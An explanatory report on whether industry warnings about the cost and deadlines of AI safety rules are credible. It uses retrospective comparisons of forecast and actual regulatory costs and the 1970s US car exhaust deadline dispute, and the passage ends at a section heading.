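# How reliable are industry claims that AI safety requirements cost too much or cannot be met on time?

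## What a cost or timing claim asserts and how it can be scored

When a government proposes a safety rule, the companies it would cover often forecast a high cost or say that nobody can comply by the proposed deadline. Lawmakers then have to decide how far to believe companies that know the most about the costs but also have the most to gain from a high estimate. Carmakers, chemical producers and listed companies have all made such forecasts, and enough of the rules they faced have taken effect for researchers to compare the forecasts with the results. The estimates tended to be too high, with many exceptions. AI developers and their trade associations now make similar forecasts, but there is a much shorter record to check them against.

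*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), which favours automating legal compliance, repeats a 2021 estimate that the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives the 17% as an overhead on development costs, alongside a figure of up to €400,000 for bringing some systems into compliance. The two 17% claims differ slightly, because a cost that makes up 17% of a total adds about 20% to the other costs. A much-quoted total of €31 billion for the European economy also dates from 2021, three years before the Act entered into force. All of these are advance estimates, made before the rules they describe applied. To check one against the cost or date observed later, a reader has to know which systems it covers, what their makers would have spent anyway, and over what period.

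AI safety requirements are mostly demands for documents, tests and controls. A law may require a company to publish a safety framework, which describes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It may also require model evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves), reports to a public body after a serious incident, outside audits, and security measures against theft of the model. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, includes among its options a duty to give information to regulators, downstream developers and users. The EU AI Act also requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, which is a check before sale that the system meets the law. High-risk systems are AI for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, or AI inside regulated products.

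Companies already do some of this work. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework with capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. The references of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) list other frameworks from Amazon, NAVER and G42. The cost of a new law depends heavily on how much of it such work already covers.

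### Four meanings of "infeasible"

A company that calls a requirement infeasible may mean any of four things, and evidence that disposes of one leaves the others standing.

A claim that a requirement cannot be met may mean that nobody knows how to do what it asks. A working example refutes this, even one from a competitor or another country. *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses* (Harrington and Morgenstern, 2004) describes two American workplace rules of the 1970s. The industry that handled vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, told the regulator that the new exposure limit was technically infeasible, but within a year of the final rule it had found a way to comply at a small fraction of the predicted cost. The regulator again counted on innovation in its rule for coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking, but the innovation never came and the industry had to get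 relief from the rule. An AI developer who says that no reliable test exists for some dangerous capability is making the same type of claim, which only a working test would refute.

A company may also mean that a method exists but would make the product unprofitable. That claim has to be tested against prices, margins and closures once the rule applies, not by a laboratory demonstration. When Sweden banned chlorinated solvents, the industry threatened to close plants or move them abroad. A later study by the economist Thomas Sterner, which Harrington and Morgenstern report, found that virtually none shut. But the government had exempted plants that made a third of all output, so the finding doesn't show what would have happened under a ban without exemptions.

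"Unprofitable" is also a stronger claim than "expensive" or "not worth the money". In *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), OSHRC, the American commission that hears disputes over workplace safety citations, quoted the Supreme Court's reading of "feasible", which was that Congress wanted goals "capable of economic and technological accomplishment" and did not ask the regulator to weigh costs against benefits. On the broadest reading that US courts have adopted, a workplace standard is economically feasible unless it would throw the whole industry into upheaval or end it, so a standard can be feasible even if it costs more than it is worth.

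A deadline claim is a statement that firms cannot meet a requirement by its legal date. It can be true even if a workable method exists, because the method may need more time. To score it, we need to know how long the slowest necessary step takes and whether any comparable firm finished early. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) gives an example from the phase-out of CFCs, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. In 1986 no commercial process existed for making the substitute HFC-134a, but from 1991 most new American cars with air conditioning used it. A carmaker that said in 1986 that it could not switch within a year would have been right, but it would have been wrong if it had said ten years.

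The remaining meaning is that a public body has not supplied something the firm needs. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, records delays in naming the national authorities for the AI Act and in publishing harmonised standards and compliance tools for high-risk systems. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, and a firm that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Anyone can verify such delays from the public record, without access to company accounts, but the record does not show whether the firm needed the missing item. A firm may comply without a harmonised standard, though with more work and more legal risk, so a late standard does not by itself make compliance impossible.

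### What goes into a cost figure

Most cost claims come down to a product of three numbers:

C = N × (1 − b) × u

N is the number of systems the rule covers (its scope), b is the share of the requirement that firms meet without the rule (existing practice), and u is what full compliance would cost for one system starting from nothing (the unit cost). C is the incremental cost, which is what firms spend beyond what they would have spent without the rule. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), the manual for officials who assess proposed EU laws, follows much the same steps. Officials estimate how many parties must comply, what each requirement costs a "normally efficient" business, and what the manual calls the business-as-usual factor, which they subtract.

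The unit cost includes staff time, overheads, equipment and outside advisers. Some of these costs arise once and others recur every year, so a figure is hard to check unless it states the period it covers. The Commission also separates administrative costs from adjustment costs. For a factory, keeping a register of its emissions is an administrative cost, and fitting filters to stay below a limit is an adjustment cost. For an AI company, the equivalents might be filing an incident report and rebuilding the security around its models. A forecast that includes only the cost of reporting will be too low if the law also requires the security work.

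Because the terms are multiplied, modest errors in each can produce a large error in the total, even if nobody lies. In an invented example, a trade association estimates the cost of a rule on model evaluations. It counts 200 covered models, assumes that developers do none of the required work yet (b = 0), and prices full compliance at €1 million per model. Its estimate is 200 × 1 × €1 million, or €200 million. Once the rule applies, it covers only 100 models, developers were already doing half of the work (b = 0.5), and full compliance costs €500,000 per model. The actual cost is 100 × 0.5 × €500,000, or €25 million. All three terms were twice their true values, so the estimate was eight times the actual cost. If the two sets of assumptions were swapped, a supporter of the rule would have promised a cost of €25 million and the industry would face a bill of €200 million.

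Real estimates go wrong in each of these places. According to Harrington and colleagues, American officials who estimated the cost of the 1990 sulphur dioxide limits missed about two million tons of reductions that railway deregulation and other outside causes would have produced anyway. This error in b made the rule look more expensive than it was. An error in N can make a rule look cheaper than it is. For three of five hazardous-waste rules that the economists Fraas and Lutter examined, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) left items such as batteries and fluorescent lamps out of its cost estimates because it was unsure whether the rules would apply to them. They did apply, and a later exemption for these wastes saved an estimated $200 million.

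Errors in a cost estimate can also cancel. Harrington and colleagues imagine a pollution rule that an agency expects to cover 100 plants at $200,000 each. If it ends up covering 200 plants at $100,000 each, the estimated total of $20 million is right, though both of its parts were wrong. In their example the plants were also cleaner to begin with than the agency thought, so each unit of pollution removed cost 50% more than forecast. The agency's estimate was therefore too high per plant, too low per unit of pollution removed, and correct in total.

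A run of estimates that proved too high is not enough to show bias, because the size of the rare underestimates also matters. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, points out that a product of uncertain terms has a lopsided distribution, with many fairly low values and a few very high ones. If two terms are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their product averages 0.25 but falls below that roughly six times in ten. A forecaster who honestly reports the average will therefore overestimate more often than not.

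### Who knows the costs, and who gains from which error

Firms know their own plants, staff and code, and regulators mostly learn about these by asking the firms. Harrington and colleagues describe American agencies that got most of their cost data from the regulated industry, sometimes through its trade association and often through contractors who hired the industry's former employees. An agency's estimate can therefore contain the industry's errors, even when the agency distrusts the industry's published total.

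A high figure also helps the firms because it may persuade a regulator to soften, postpone or drop a rule. No one has an equally strong reason to correct it. Worried companies will tell an agency when its estimate is far too low, but not when it is far too high.

Companies also overestimate costs without intending to. A company's analyst can quickly estimate the cost of a draft rule from the price of equipment already on the market. Finding a cheaper method takes engineering time, which few firms will spend on a draft that may change. The resulting estimate is sincere but too high. Outsiders can't tell it from a strategic overestimate, which is a reason to score claims by their results rather than the motives behind them.

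Firms sometimes gain from a low estimate. The economist Evan Kwerel showed in 1977 that when a regulator plans to charge a fee for pollution, companies gain by understating their cleanup costs, because a regulator who thinks cleanup is cheap will set a lower fee. Some companies may even want the rule. Du Pont held patents on several substitutes for CFCs, and Harrington and colleagues suggest that it may have seen the phase-out as a chance to gain market share. An AI developer that already runs the evaluations in a bill might not mind if its rivals had to start paying for them.

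Supporters of a rule, unlike most of the firms it covers, benefit from a low cost estimate, because it makes the bill easier to pass and the true cost appears only after the bill is law. The clearest examples come from public works, where a project's sponsor has a similar incentive. Harrington and colleagues cite Robert Caro's account of Robert Moses, the official behind much of New York's construction between the 1920s and the 1960s, who routinely understated costs to win approval and raised them several-fold once work had begun. They also cite a study of rail projects in eight American cities, where local officials underestimated building costs and grossly overestimated passenger numbers. This evidence concerns construction rather than regulation, and Harrington and colleagues found no systematic understatement in the forecasts of the two federal agencies they studied most closely. Still,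 a campaigner's claim that a rule will cost almost nothing needs the same check as a trade association's warning.

### Scoring a claim

A claim can turn out right, too high, too low or untestable. Harrington and colleagues offer a workable way to distinguish the first three for cost figures. They call an estimate accurate if the actual cost falls within its stated range or, where it gave a single number, within 25% of that number. An estimate of €100 million is therefore accurate if the actual cost is between €75 million and €125 million. The total and the unit cost need separate scores because one can be too high while the other is too low.

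A claim that a deadline cannot be met is correct if firms that seriously tried to comply missed the date for the reason they had given. If they met it, the claim was too high because it overstated the time they needed. A supporter's claim that the date left plenty of time was too low if those firms missed it.

Three obstacles push many claims into the untestable group or make the score misleading.

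Governments often weaken a rule between the estimate and the day it applies. A study of twelve EPA rules, cited by Harrington and colleagues, found cost-saving changes during the drafting of every one. Agencies do not always update their estimates to match, so comparing an early estimate with the final cost may mean comparing two different rules. If exemptions have removed half of the covered systems, it is fair to halve the estimate before comparing. Weak enforcement distorts the comparison in the same way, even when the text of the rule stays the same. After the American coke-oven standard of 1976, the industry spent far less than the regulator had forecast, largely because many plants did not fully comply. Complying cost more than forecast, so the total makes the estimate look too high even though the estimated unit cost was too low.

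A warning about cost or timing can also lead a government to postpone the rule that would have tested it. Harrington and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which an industry warns of bankruptcies, the government postpones the rule, compliance later proves cheap, and critics call the warning a false alarm. But the extra time may have made compliance cheap, and the warning might have come true if the rule had applied at once. Delay does not always help. The American vehicle inspection programme ran far behind its 1992 deadline, and its costs were still well above the estimate. In the EU, the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 so that the necessary standards and support measures would be in place. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National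 Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Nobody can now observe how many firms would have met the earlier date. The postponement shows that legislators found the case for delay persuasive, but it doesn't show that the case was correct.

The most common obstacle is that nobody measured the outcome. Harrington and Morgenstern contacted experts around the world and found only a handful of rules with usable before-and-after estimates of both cost and effect. Company spending is usually confidential. Even where the figures are available, one purchase may serve several purposes. Analysts still disagree about how much of the cost of electronic fuel injection to attribute to American clean-air law, because fuel-economy rules and competition would also have pushed carmakers towards it. AI evaluations will raise the same difficulty, because a test that finds a dangerous behaviour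 may also find a fault that customers would have complained about. Agencies also gain little from reviewing their own forecasts and may embarrass themselves by doing so.

Published comparisons often contain fewer numbers than their summaries suggest. Simpson could use only seven of the 28 cases in the later, journal version of the study by Harrington and colleagues, because the others lacked figures or gave only unit costs. He also notes that no one can check an estimate for a rule that a government never issued. A warning that stops a bill therefore cannot be scored, whether or not it was sound.

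## What comparisons of estimated and actual regulatory costs have found

Economists have compared advance cost estimates with later ones for many rules that took effect, and most later reviews draw on the count by Harrington and colleagues. They included a rule if an agency with real expertise in cost analysis had estimated its cost beforehand and someone, usually an academic or another independent analyst, had made a fairly detailed estimate afterwards. The team searched the literature and consulted more than 50 specialists. Some specialists were sure that good evidence existed for particular rules, but the team could find none for several of those rules. The final sample had 25 rules: ten from the EPA, eight from OSHA (the American workplace safety regulator), four from California, and one each from Singapore, Norway and Canada.

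For each rule, the team applied the 25% test to forecasts of the total cost, the unit cost (usually the cost per ton of pollution removed) and the amount of pollution or exposure the rule would remove.

| Forecast | Too high | Too low | Accurate | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Unit cost | 12 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Quantity removed | 9 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

The abstract of this 1999 working paper reports that 12 total-cost estimates were too high and 6 too low, but the rule-by-rule results show only 2 too low. In the 2000 journal version, which covers 28 rules, Harrington and colleagues found 14 too high and 3 too low. Quoting the abstract's counts therefore makes the record look more balanced than it was.

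Both underestimates in the working paper concern fairly small rules. The EPA expected one of them, a ban on the pesticide aldicarb, to cost $135 million. Farmers switched to the substitutes the agency had predicted, but these worked less well, and the spread of a potato virus alone may have cost more than $100 million. The other, an OSHA rule on work platforms for tall buildings, saved less money than the agency had promised.

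For the 18 federal rules, the unit cost estimates were too high six times, too low six times and accurate six times. The excess of high estimates comes entirely from the Californian and foreign rules, where six of seven were too high. The two federal agencies were therefore about as likely to overestimate as underestimate the cost of removing a ton of pollution, but they usually overestimated the total cost.

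### Errors of quantity, compliance and innovation

Agencies often got the total cost wrong because they misjudged how much pollution there was to remove. Suppose an agency expects a rule to remove 100,000 tons of a pollutant at €1,000 a ton, or €100 million in total. If the plants are cleaner than the agency thought and only 50,000 tons remain to be removed, the rule costs €50 million. The public also gets half the expected health benefit, so the ratio of benefit to cost is the same as forecast. An advocate who compares the lower cost with the original benefit forecast makes the rule look twice as cost-effective as it was.

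Two OSHA rules show how this happens. A consultant's estimate for the 1972 asbestos limit was double the true cost because it assumed that workers' exposure was much higher than it was. For the cotton dust limit, OSHA forecast that textile makers would spend $280.3 million a year, but they spent about $82.8 million. The agency had counted too many plants and workers. The industry was also buying modern machinery to keep up with foreign competitors, which made dust easier to control. Every error of this type in the sample made the forecast cost too high, although Harrington and colleagues point out that an agency could just as easily assume too little pollution and make the forecast too low.

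Incomplete compliance also lowers both the cost and the benefit. OSHA expected its 1978 limit on workplace lead to require $150 million of capital spending, mostly on engineering controls. By 1994 companies had spent $20 million, relying instead on hygiene and protective gear for workers, and the air in the plants still contained more lead than the rule allowed. As with the coke-oven standard, the unit-cost estimate was too low and the total too high. Harrington and colleagues note that compliance differed substantially from the agency's assumptions for four of the 12 rules with overestimated totals.

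In other cases firms complied fully but found a cheaper method than the regulator had assumed. American law often requires a regulator to identify a technology that can meet a standard, and the regulator then bases its cost estimate on that technology. Firms may use any method that works, so they adopt the regulator's choice only if they find nothing cheaper. The estimate is therefore closer to a maximum than to a best guess. OSHA forecast that its formaldehyde rule would cost metal foundries $11.4 million a year, assuming they would install ventilation or enclose their equipment. Many could instead buy existing low-formaldehyde materials, and the actual cost was about $6 million.

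The cheaper method can be simple. When American officials set a limit for the toxic chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, they worked from an estimate that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers took steps to protect their herds, and only three cows had to be destroyed.

Firms often comply with rules in ways that regulators did not expect. In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) examined 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 major EPA rules and found that for nearly 70% of the rules, firms had complied in substantially different ways from those the agency had analysed. They also surveyed six groups of proposed causes of errors in cost estimates. They list only one, the neglect of innovation, as mainly making estimates too high. Omitted costs, such as short-run adjustment, mainly make them too low. The other four, which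 include wrong baselines and long delays, can push an estimate either way.

Official forecasts may also have improved. Agencies overestimated the total costs of all five federal rules in the sample that predate 1981, when the White House expanded its oversight of rulemaking. Among the later rules that Harrington and colleagues could score, five estimates were too high, two were too low and four were accurate. The agencies got better at forecasting quantities, but their unit-cost estimates did not become more accurate.

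### Industry's figures against the regulator's

All of these scores are for regulators' estimates. Harrington and colleagues left out industry's own estimates because companies may overstate costs for strategic reasons. Their count is therefore only indirect evidence about industry warnings, through the data agencies took from firms. A trade association's forecast for an AI law is closer to the estimates they excluded, and few researchers have separately compared those with actual costs.

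In the oldest comparison, from 1980, the consultancy Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett checked forecasts of capital spending on five pollution rules of the 1970s. According to Simpson, industry overestimated spending on four of the five rules, and the EPA on three. The EPA's forecasts ranged from 26% below reported spending to 156% above it, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. The figures for actual spending are rough because the consultants relied partly on a census survey that recorded pollution spending by sector, not by rule.

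A later study by Anderson and Sherwood compared forecast and actual price increases for six American rules on fuel quality and eleven on vehicle emissions. Most forecasts were too high, but the EPA's tended to be closer than industry's. Prices are an imperfect measure of regulatory costs, because a manufacturer may absorb part of a cost or raise prices for other reasons.

Among the cases with an industry estimate, a regulator's estimate and an actual cost, the widest gap is for California's low-emission vehicle standard. In 1994 industry estimated the extra cost at $788 per car and the state regulator estimated $114. The regulator's 1998 survey found an actual cost of $83, so industry's estimate was about nine and a half times the actual cost and the regulator's was 37% too high. But the regulator ran the survey that supported its own estimate, and later analyses by others produced quite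 different results, mainly because they treated indirect costs differently. That difference in definition may also explain some of industry's overestimate. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because in the economy-wide models that Harrington and colleagues cite, the long-run cost of regulation to society is only 30 to 50% above what firms spend directly.

In 1997 the economist Hart Hodges compared early cost estimates, mainly industry's, with later figures for twelve environmental and workplace rules. All twelve estimates were too high, and eleven were more than double the later figure. This is the most damaging result for industry, but it deserves somewhat less weight because Hodges and a co-author, Eban Goodstein, did not always adjust for what firms would have done without the rule. For some rules, they also compared an early forecast with a later one because no outcome was available.

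In Europe, a 2002 study from the Stockholm Environment Institute examined the estimates that industry presented in negotiations over new rules. It found them consistently higher than the actual costs, but Simpson's account of it gives no ratios. The European results that he does report with numbers do not separate industry's estimates from official ones:

- In Britain, a team that used the 25% test on eight rules scored five estimates as too high, two as too low and one as accurate.
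- For four of five EU environmental directives, the estimate was at least twice the outcome, and for the fifth it was about right.
- In the Netherlands, five of eight estimates were too high, but the combined forecast of just over €12 billion was only 13% above the actual cost.

These comparisons support more scepticism about industry estimates than about official ones. They do not justify a standard discount on industry estimates, because the overestimates range from slight to almost tenfold and the largest come from the weakest measurements.

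### Sulphur dioxide permits

Advocates of regulation often cite the American sulphur dioxide programme as proof that rules cost less than people fear. In 1990 Congress limited power plants' total emissions to reduce acid rain, and it let the plants trade permits that each allowed one ton of emissions. Plants that could cut emissions cheaply sold their spare permits to plants that could not, so the permit price tended towards the marginal cost, which is the cost of removing the last and most expensive ton that the limit required.

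Early industry forecasts ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits traded at about $75 in 1997 and about $150 by January 1999. The official forecast was much lower than $1,500, but critics have used the gap between the industry figure and these prices as evidence that the government overestimates costs. For the first phase of the programme, Harrington and colleagues use a 1990 study by the consultancy ICF, which put the marginal cost at $199 to $226 a ton. Dallas Burtraw, an economist they cite, considers the fair comparison to be a forecast of $250 against a price of about $125, and on that view the official forecast was twice the actual price, not ten or twenty times it.

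The marginal cost fell for several reasons that forecasters had missed. They expected scrubbers, which remove sulphur from a plant's exhaust gases, to capture 80 to 85% of the sulphur, but scrubbers captured about 95% and broke down less often than expected. Forecasters had also assumed that older boilers could burn a mixture with only 5% low-sulphur coal, but engineers found by experiment that some could take 40% after minor modifications. The trading system encouraged such methods because a plant could sell a permit for every extra ton of emissions it avoided. The railway deregulation also helped by making it much cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from the western states.

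The total cost of the programme's first phase was within the forecast range, despite the low permit price. ICF had expected the phase to cost between $450 million and $860 million a year, and two later studies put the cost in 1995 at $726 million and $832 million. Power companies had spent heavily on scrubbers and cut emissions by more than the law required, saving the unused permits for later. Harrington and colleagues therefore score the unit-cost estimate for this phase as too high and the total-cost estimate as accurate.

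The record for the second phase, which began in 2000, is less clear. ICF had forecast that it would cost $1.6 billion to $5.3 billion a year by 2010. New studies in the late 1990s estimated $1.0 billion to $1.8 billion, and Harrington and colleagues classed ICF's forecast as too high. But the phase had not yet started, so they were comparing one forecast with another, which they criticised Goodstein and Hodges for doing.

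Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, classifies the cost estimate for the same phase as too low, although it is the best-known example of an overestimate. He relies on a study of power plants in 2002 by Chan, Chupp, Cropper and Muller, who found that companies had installed more scrubbers than necessary and that almost a quarter of generating units were not using the cheapest way to comply. They blamed political and institutional constraints in the states, which the original analysis had ignored. Morgenstern compares actual costs with a modelled least-cost solution, so his finding does not directly contradict the earlier review's conclusion that the estimate was too high.

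### How far an average ratio can mislead

Simpson, in a working paper for the EPA, reviewed ten surveys of forecast accuracy and found more overestimates than underestimates in each. The surveys are not independent, since several reuse the same cases. The largest he describes is a 2005 White House budget office survey of 47 rules, which took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues. Of the 40 rules with comparable figures, 16 had estimates that were too high, 12 too low and 12 about right, a much narrower margin between overestimates and underestimates than in the smaller surveys.

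Many surveys also report the average ratio of estimated to actual cost, which Simpson shows exceeds one even when the forecasts have no upward bias. Suppose half of all estimates are double the actual cost and the rest are half of it. The errors are symmetrical, but the ratios, 2 and 0.5, average 1.25, so a reader might wrongly conclude that forecasters overestimate costs by 25%.

The average ratio of forecast to actual cost can exceed 1 even when an agency has underestimated the total. If an agency forecasts €100 million for each of two rules, and one costs €50 million and the other €200 million, the average ratio is again 1.25, but the rules cost €250 million in all against a forecast of €200 million. This can happen because an overestimate can produce a ratio of 5 or 10, while even a severe underestimate can only bring the ratio down towards zero.

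In Simpson's example, a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150. The best forecast is 100, so the ratio of estimated to actual cost is 2 if the rule costs 50 and two-thirds if it costs 150. The average ratio is 1.33, even with the best possible forecast.

He proposed a different test, which fits a straight line to pairs of estimated and actual costs. If forecasts are right on average, the line should pass through zero and have a slope of one. For the 18 rules with usable figures, the slope was 0.948 with a standard error of 0.084, and the intercept was close to zero. He therefore could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased.

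This is weak evidence of accuracy. With a standard error of that size, the data are also compatible with a slope of 0.8 or 1.1. Eight of the 18 rules were Dutch and only one came from the EPA. Simpson calls the set a convenience sample and suspects that rules with good records before and after had also been analysed more carefully than most. Individual forecasts were often poor, with ratios of estimate to outcome ranging from about 0.2 to 11. He also excluded industry's estimates, so his result does not show that trade associations' figures are reliable. It does weaken the case for cutting every official estimate by a fixed percentage.

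### Newer studies

The surveys that Simpson reviewed mostly recombined old cases. Resources for the Future, the American research institute where Harrington and Morgenstern worked, later commissioned nine new case studies, which provided 34 comparisons between forecast and outcome. Morgenstern reports that of the 12 cost forecasts, ten were too high, two were too low and none was accurate. Of the 22 forecasts of benefits or effectiveness, ten were too high, six were too low and six were accurate.

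The tally of ten overestimates to two underestimates includes some studies more than once. Five of the overestimates come from a single study of efficiency standards for household appliances, and four concern one loan programme for water treatment, counted separately in four states. If each study counts once, three found overestimates and two found underestimates.

One weakness of the appliance study is that it credits the standards with every fall in price beyond the government's forecast, including any that ordinary technical progress would have brought. It may also have missed a cost of front-loading washing machines, which the standards had encouraged. Owners of these machines won a class-action settlement over mould.

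The two underestimates concern the second phase of the EPA's sulphur dioxide programme and its requirement to blend biofuels into petrol and diesel. Refiners can meet the biofuel requirement by buying credits, so the credit price is an upper limit on the cost of compliance. In 2013 and again in 2014, credit prices rose to as much as 15 times the EPA's cost estimate. Speculation probably accounts for part of the increase, but average prices were also well above the estimate. The EPA had counted on advanced biofuels and new fuelling infrastructure that arrived late, and it had not allowed for swings in the price of oil. Prices fell only after the agency announced that it would lower the required quantities.

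A rare, large underestimate like this can outweigh many modest overestimates when costs are added up. The biofuel forecast was too optimistic about new technology, while the appliance forecasts were too pessimistic. Morgenstern sees only a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits, and he declines to draw statistical conclusions because the cases are so few and so different.

Fraas and colleagues are more cautious. They call the older reviews' conclusions largely suggestive because the reviews share many of their cases, rely partly on unpublished work and sometimes use price changes or capital spending in place of full costs. Of the 18 EPA rules in the budget office's survey, only five were economically significant. Their own 28 studies were peer-reviewed, but most examine how firms complied, and only a few address a rule's total cost. EPA (2014) likewise judged the evidence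 added by its four case studies "insufficient to draw broad conclusions" about how the agency estimates costs.

### Which rules get studied

Researchers study the rules for which they can get data, and *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* (Fraas and Egorenkov, 2018) names the lack of plant-level records as a main barrier. Studies of electricity dominate the field because American power plants report detailed figures to the government. Rules that use market incentives are a tiny fraction of all regulation but made up eight of the 25 in Harrington and colleagues' sample, partly because permit trading produces a public price. Harrington and colleagues add that economists like these policies and enjoy studying them. Agencies had overestimated the costs of seven of the eight, so the sample may exaggerate how often costs are lower than estimated.

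Resources for the Future tried to avoid this problem by studying whole classes of rules, such as every American limit on toxic air pollutants from industry. The data were inadequate, so it chose its cases through two competitions instead. The judges looked for originality and scientific merit, which do not produce a representative sample.

Harrington and colleagues counted only 12 overestimates and 2 underestimates, so small decisions about what to include also matter. They left out a rule requiring an extra brake light on cars, which cost about twice its forecast, because they had limited themselves to environmental and workplace rules. Including it would have added a third underestimate. For the CFC phase-out, they scored a 1986 estimate that was too high instead of a revised 1988 estimate that was about right, because the earlier one had more influence on the American decision to sign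 the international treaty. Using the later estimate would have meant one fewer overestimate.

Every sample leaves out the rules that governments abandoned, which can bias the results in either direction. Suppose three proposed rules would each cost €100 million, and officials estimate the costs at €50 million, €100 million and €150 million. If the government drops the rule with the highest estimate, the average estimate for the other two is €75 million, so the officials seem to underestimate costs even though their three estimates were right on average. If governments often drop rules this way, forecasters overestimate costs more often than the samples show.

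Now suppose that an industry predicts a cost of €150 million for each of three rules that would actually cost €50 million, €100 million and €150 million. Officials work out the true cost of the third rule and drop it because it is too expensive. The record then includes the industry's two overestimates but not its one accurate prediction. Which distortion is larger depends on why governments dropped the rules they did, and studies that begin with rules in force contain no evidence about that.

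## Car exhaust limits in the United States, 1970 to 1981

The American dispute over car exhaust was mainly about deadlines, whereas most forecasts in the cost studies were about money. On 31 December 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require 90% cuts in three pollutants from new cars within about five years. The carmakers said they could not meet the dates. The EPA and Congress then postponed the limits, which took effect between five and eighteen years late, so the warnings about the original dates were never fully tested.

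### The limits and the warnings

The law covered hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel), carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. From model year 1975, new cars had to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed. A 90% cut in nitrogen oxides was due in model year 1976. The new limits were 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. A car without controls emitted about 8.7 grams of hydrocarbons, 87 of carbon monoxide and 3.5 of nitrogen oxides per mile, according to the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), which reprints the EPA's later ruling on the deadline. *Effect of Emissions Regulation on Vehicle Attributes, Cost, and Price* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004), a study for California's regulators, reports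 that a car had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles. Its maker could be fined up to $10,000 for each car that exceeded the limits.

Congress knew that no company could yet build such a car for sale. Economists call this kind of rule technology-forcing, because it demands a result that existing technology cannot deliver. Equitable Growth (2016), an American research organisation, calls the 1970 Act probably the most famous American example. Federal law had previously tied exhaust limits to existing technology, and progress was slow. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls, according to *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling on the deadline. Some engineers welcomed the new approach. Historian Ann Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* describes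 how the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers backed the Act because individual buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars.

Edward Cole, the president of General Motors (GM), wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Edmund Muskie, in September 1970 that meeting the limits "simply is not technologically possible within the time frame required". His full letter, printed in the Congressional Record's *National Air Quality Standards Act of 1970* (1970), was more qualified. Cole said that hand-built laboratory cars had achieved very low emissions, but that GM did not know how to mass-produce cars that would stay clean for 50,000 miles. He also expected GM to meet the weaker limits the government had already proposed for 1975.

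Ford went further, with its executive vice president, Lee Iacocca, saying that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles". The quotation comes from the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects failed industry warnings, but Autocar prints a 1970 company statement that uses nearly the same words and includes a date, 1 January 1975.

Ernest Starkman, a GM vice president, told senators in March 1972 that his company would reach the limits eventually: "I think we can do it, but for 1975, no." The hearing is recorded in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Implementation of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970* (1972). The Cry Wolf Project quotes him as saying that a "complete stoppage of the entire production" was conceivable if GM had to fit catalytic converters to all its 1975 models. The project's site gives two dates for this remark, 1972 and March 1973.

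A catalytic converter, or catalyst, sits in the exhaust pipe and burns off pollutants from the engine. Chrysler argued in 1973 that a large share of these devices would fail in customers' cars, and that recalls and warranty claims would then ruin the manufacturers. It reported failure rates of "up to 40 percent" in its own tests.

### The EPA's refusal in 1972

Congress had allowed for the possibility that the companies were right. The head of the EPA could suspend the 1975 limits for one year, but only if he found that:

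1. the suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health;
2. the company had made all good faith efforts to comply;
3. the company had established that effective technology was not available in time;
4. a study by the National Academy of Sciences, and other information, had not indicated that it was.

William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, had 60 days to decide once a company applied. Volvo applied on 13 March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and GM followed within weeks. Ruckelshaus held hearings in April and refused all five applications on 12 May, saying the companies had not shown that technology was unavailable.

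He had results from 500 test cars. Only one had met both limits, and none had stayed within them for 50,000 miles, so the refusal depended on a forecast. EPA staff took a car's emissions at 4,000 miles, by which point the engine has settled down, and projected them forward:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

A factor above 1 means that a car's emissions rise with age. The Academy used 2.5. For Ford's cars the EPA calculated 0.80 for hydrocarbons and 0.83 for carbon monoxide, which meant that their emissions would fall, and it never explained why. Under the Academy's factor, a car that emits 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.75 grams at 50,000 miles, nearly twice the limit. Under the EPA's factor, the same car would emit 0.24 grams, well under the limit.

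The forecasts for the other two companies were no more reliable. For Chrysler, the EPA excluded some high readings that it blamed on faults outside the catalyst, although customers' cars would have such faults too. GM had done little testing of the type of catalyst that the EPA thought most effective, so the staff took the exhaust of GM cars with no catalyst and calculated how much pollution a catalyst tested mainly on Fords would have removed. The forecast for the whole industry was based on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical GM car.

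### The court's ruling on proof and error

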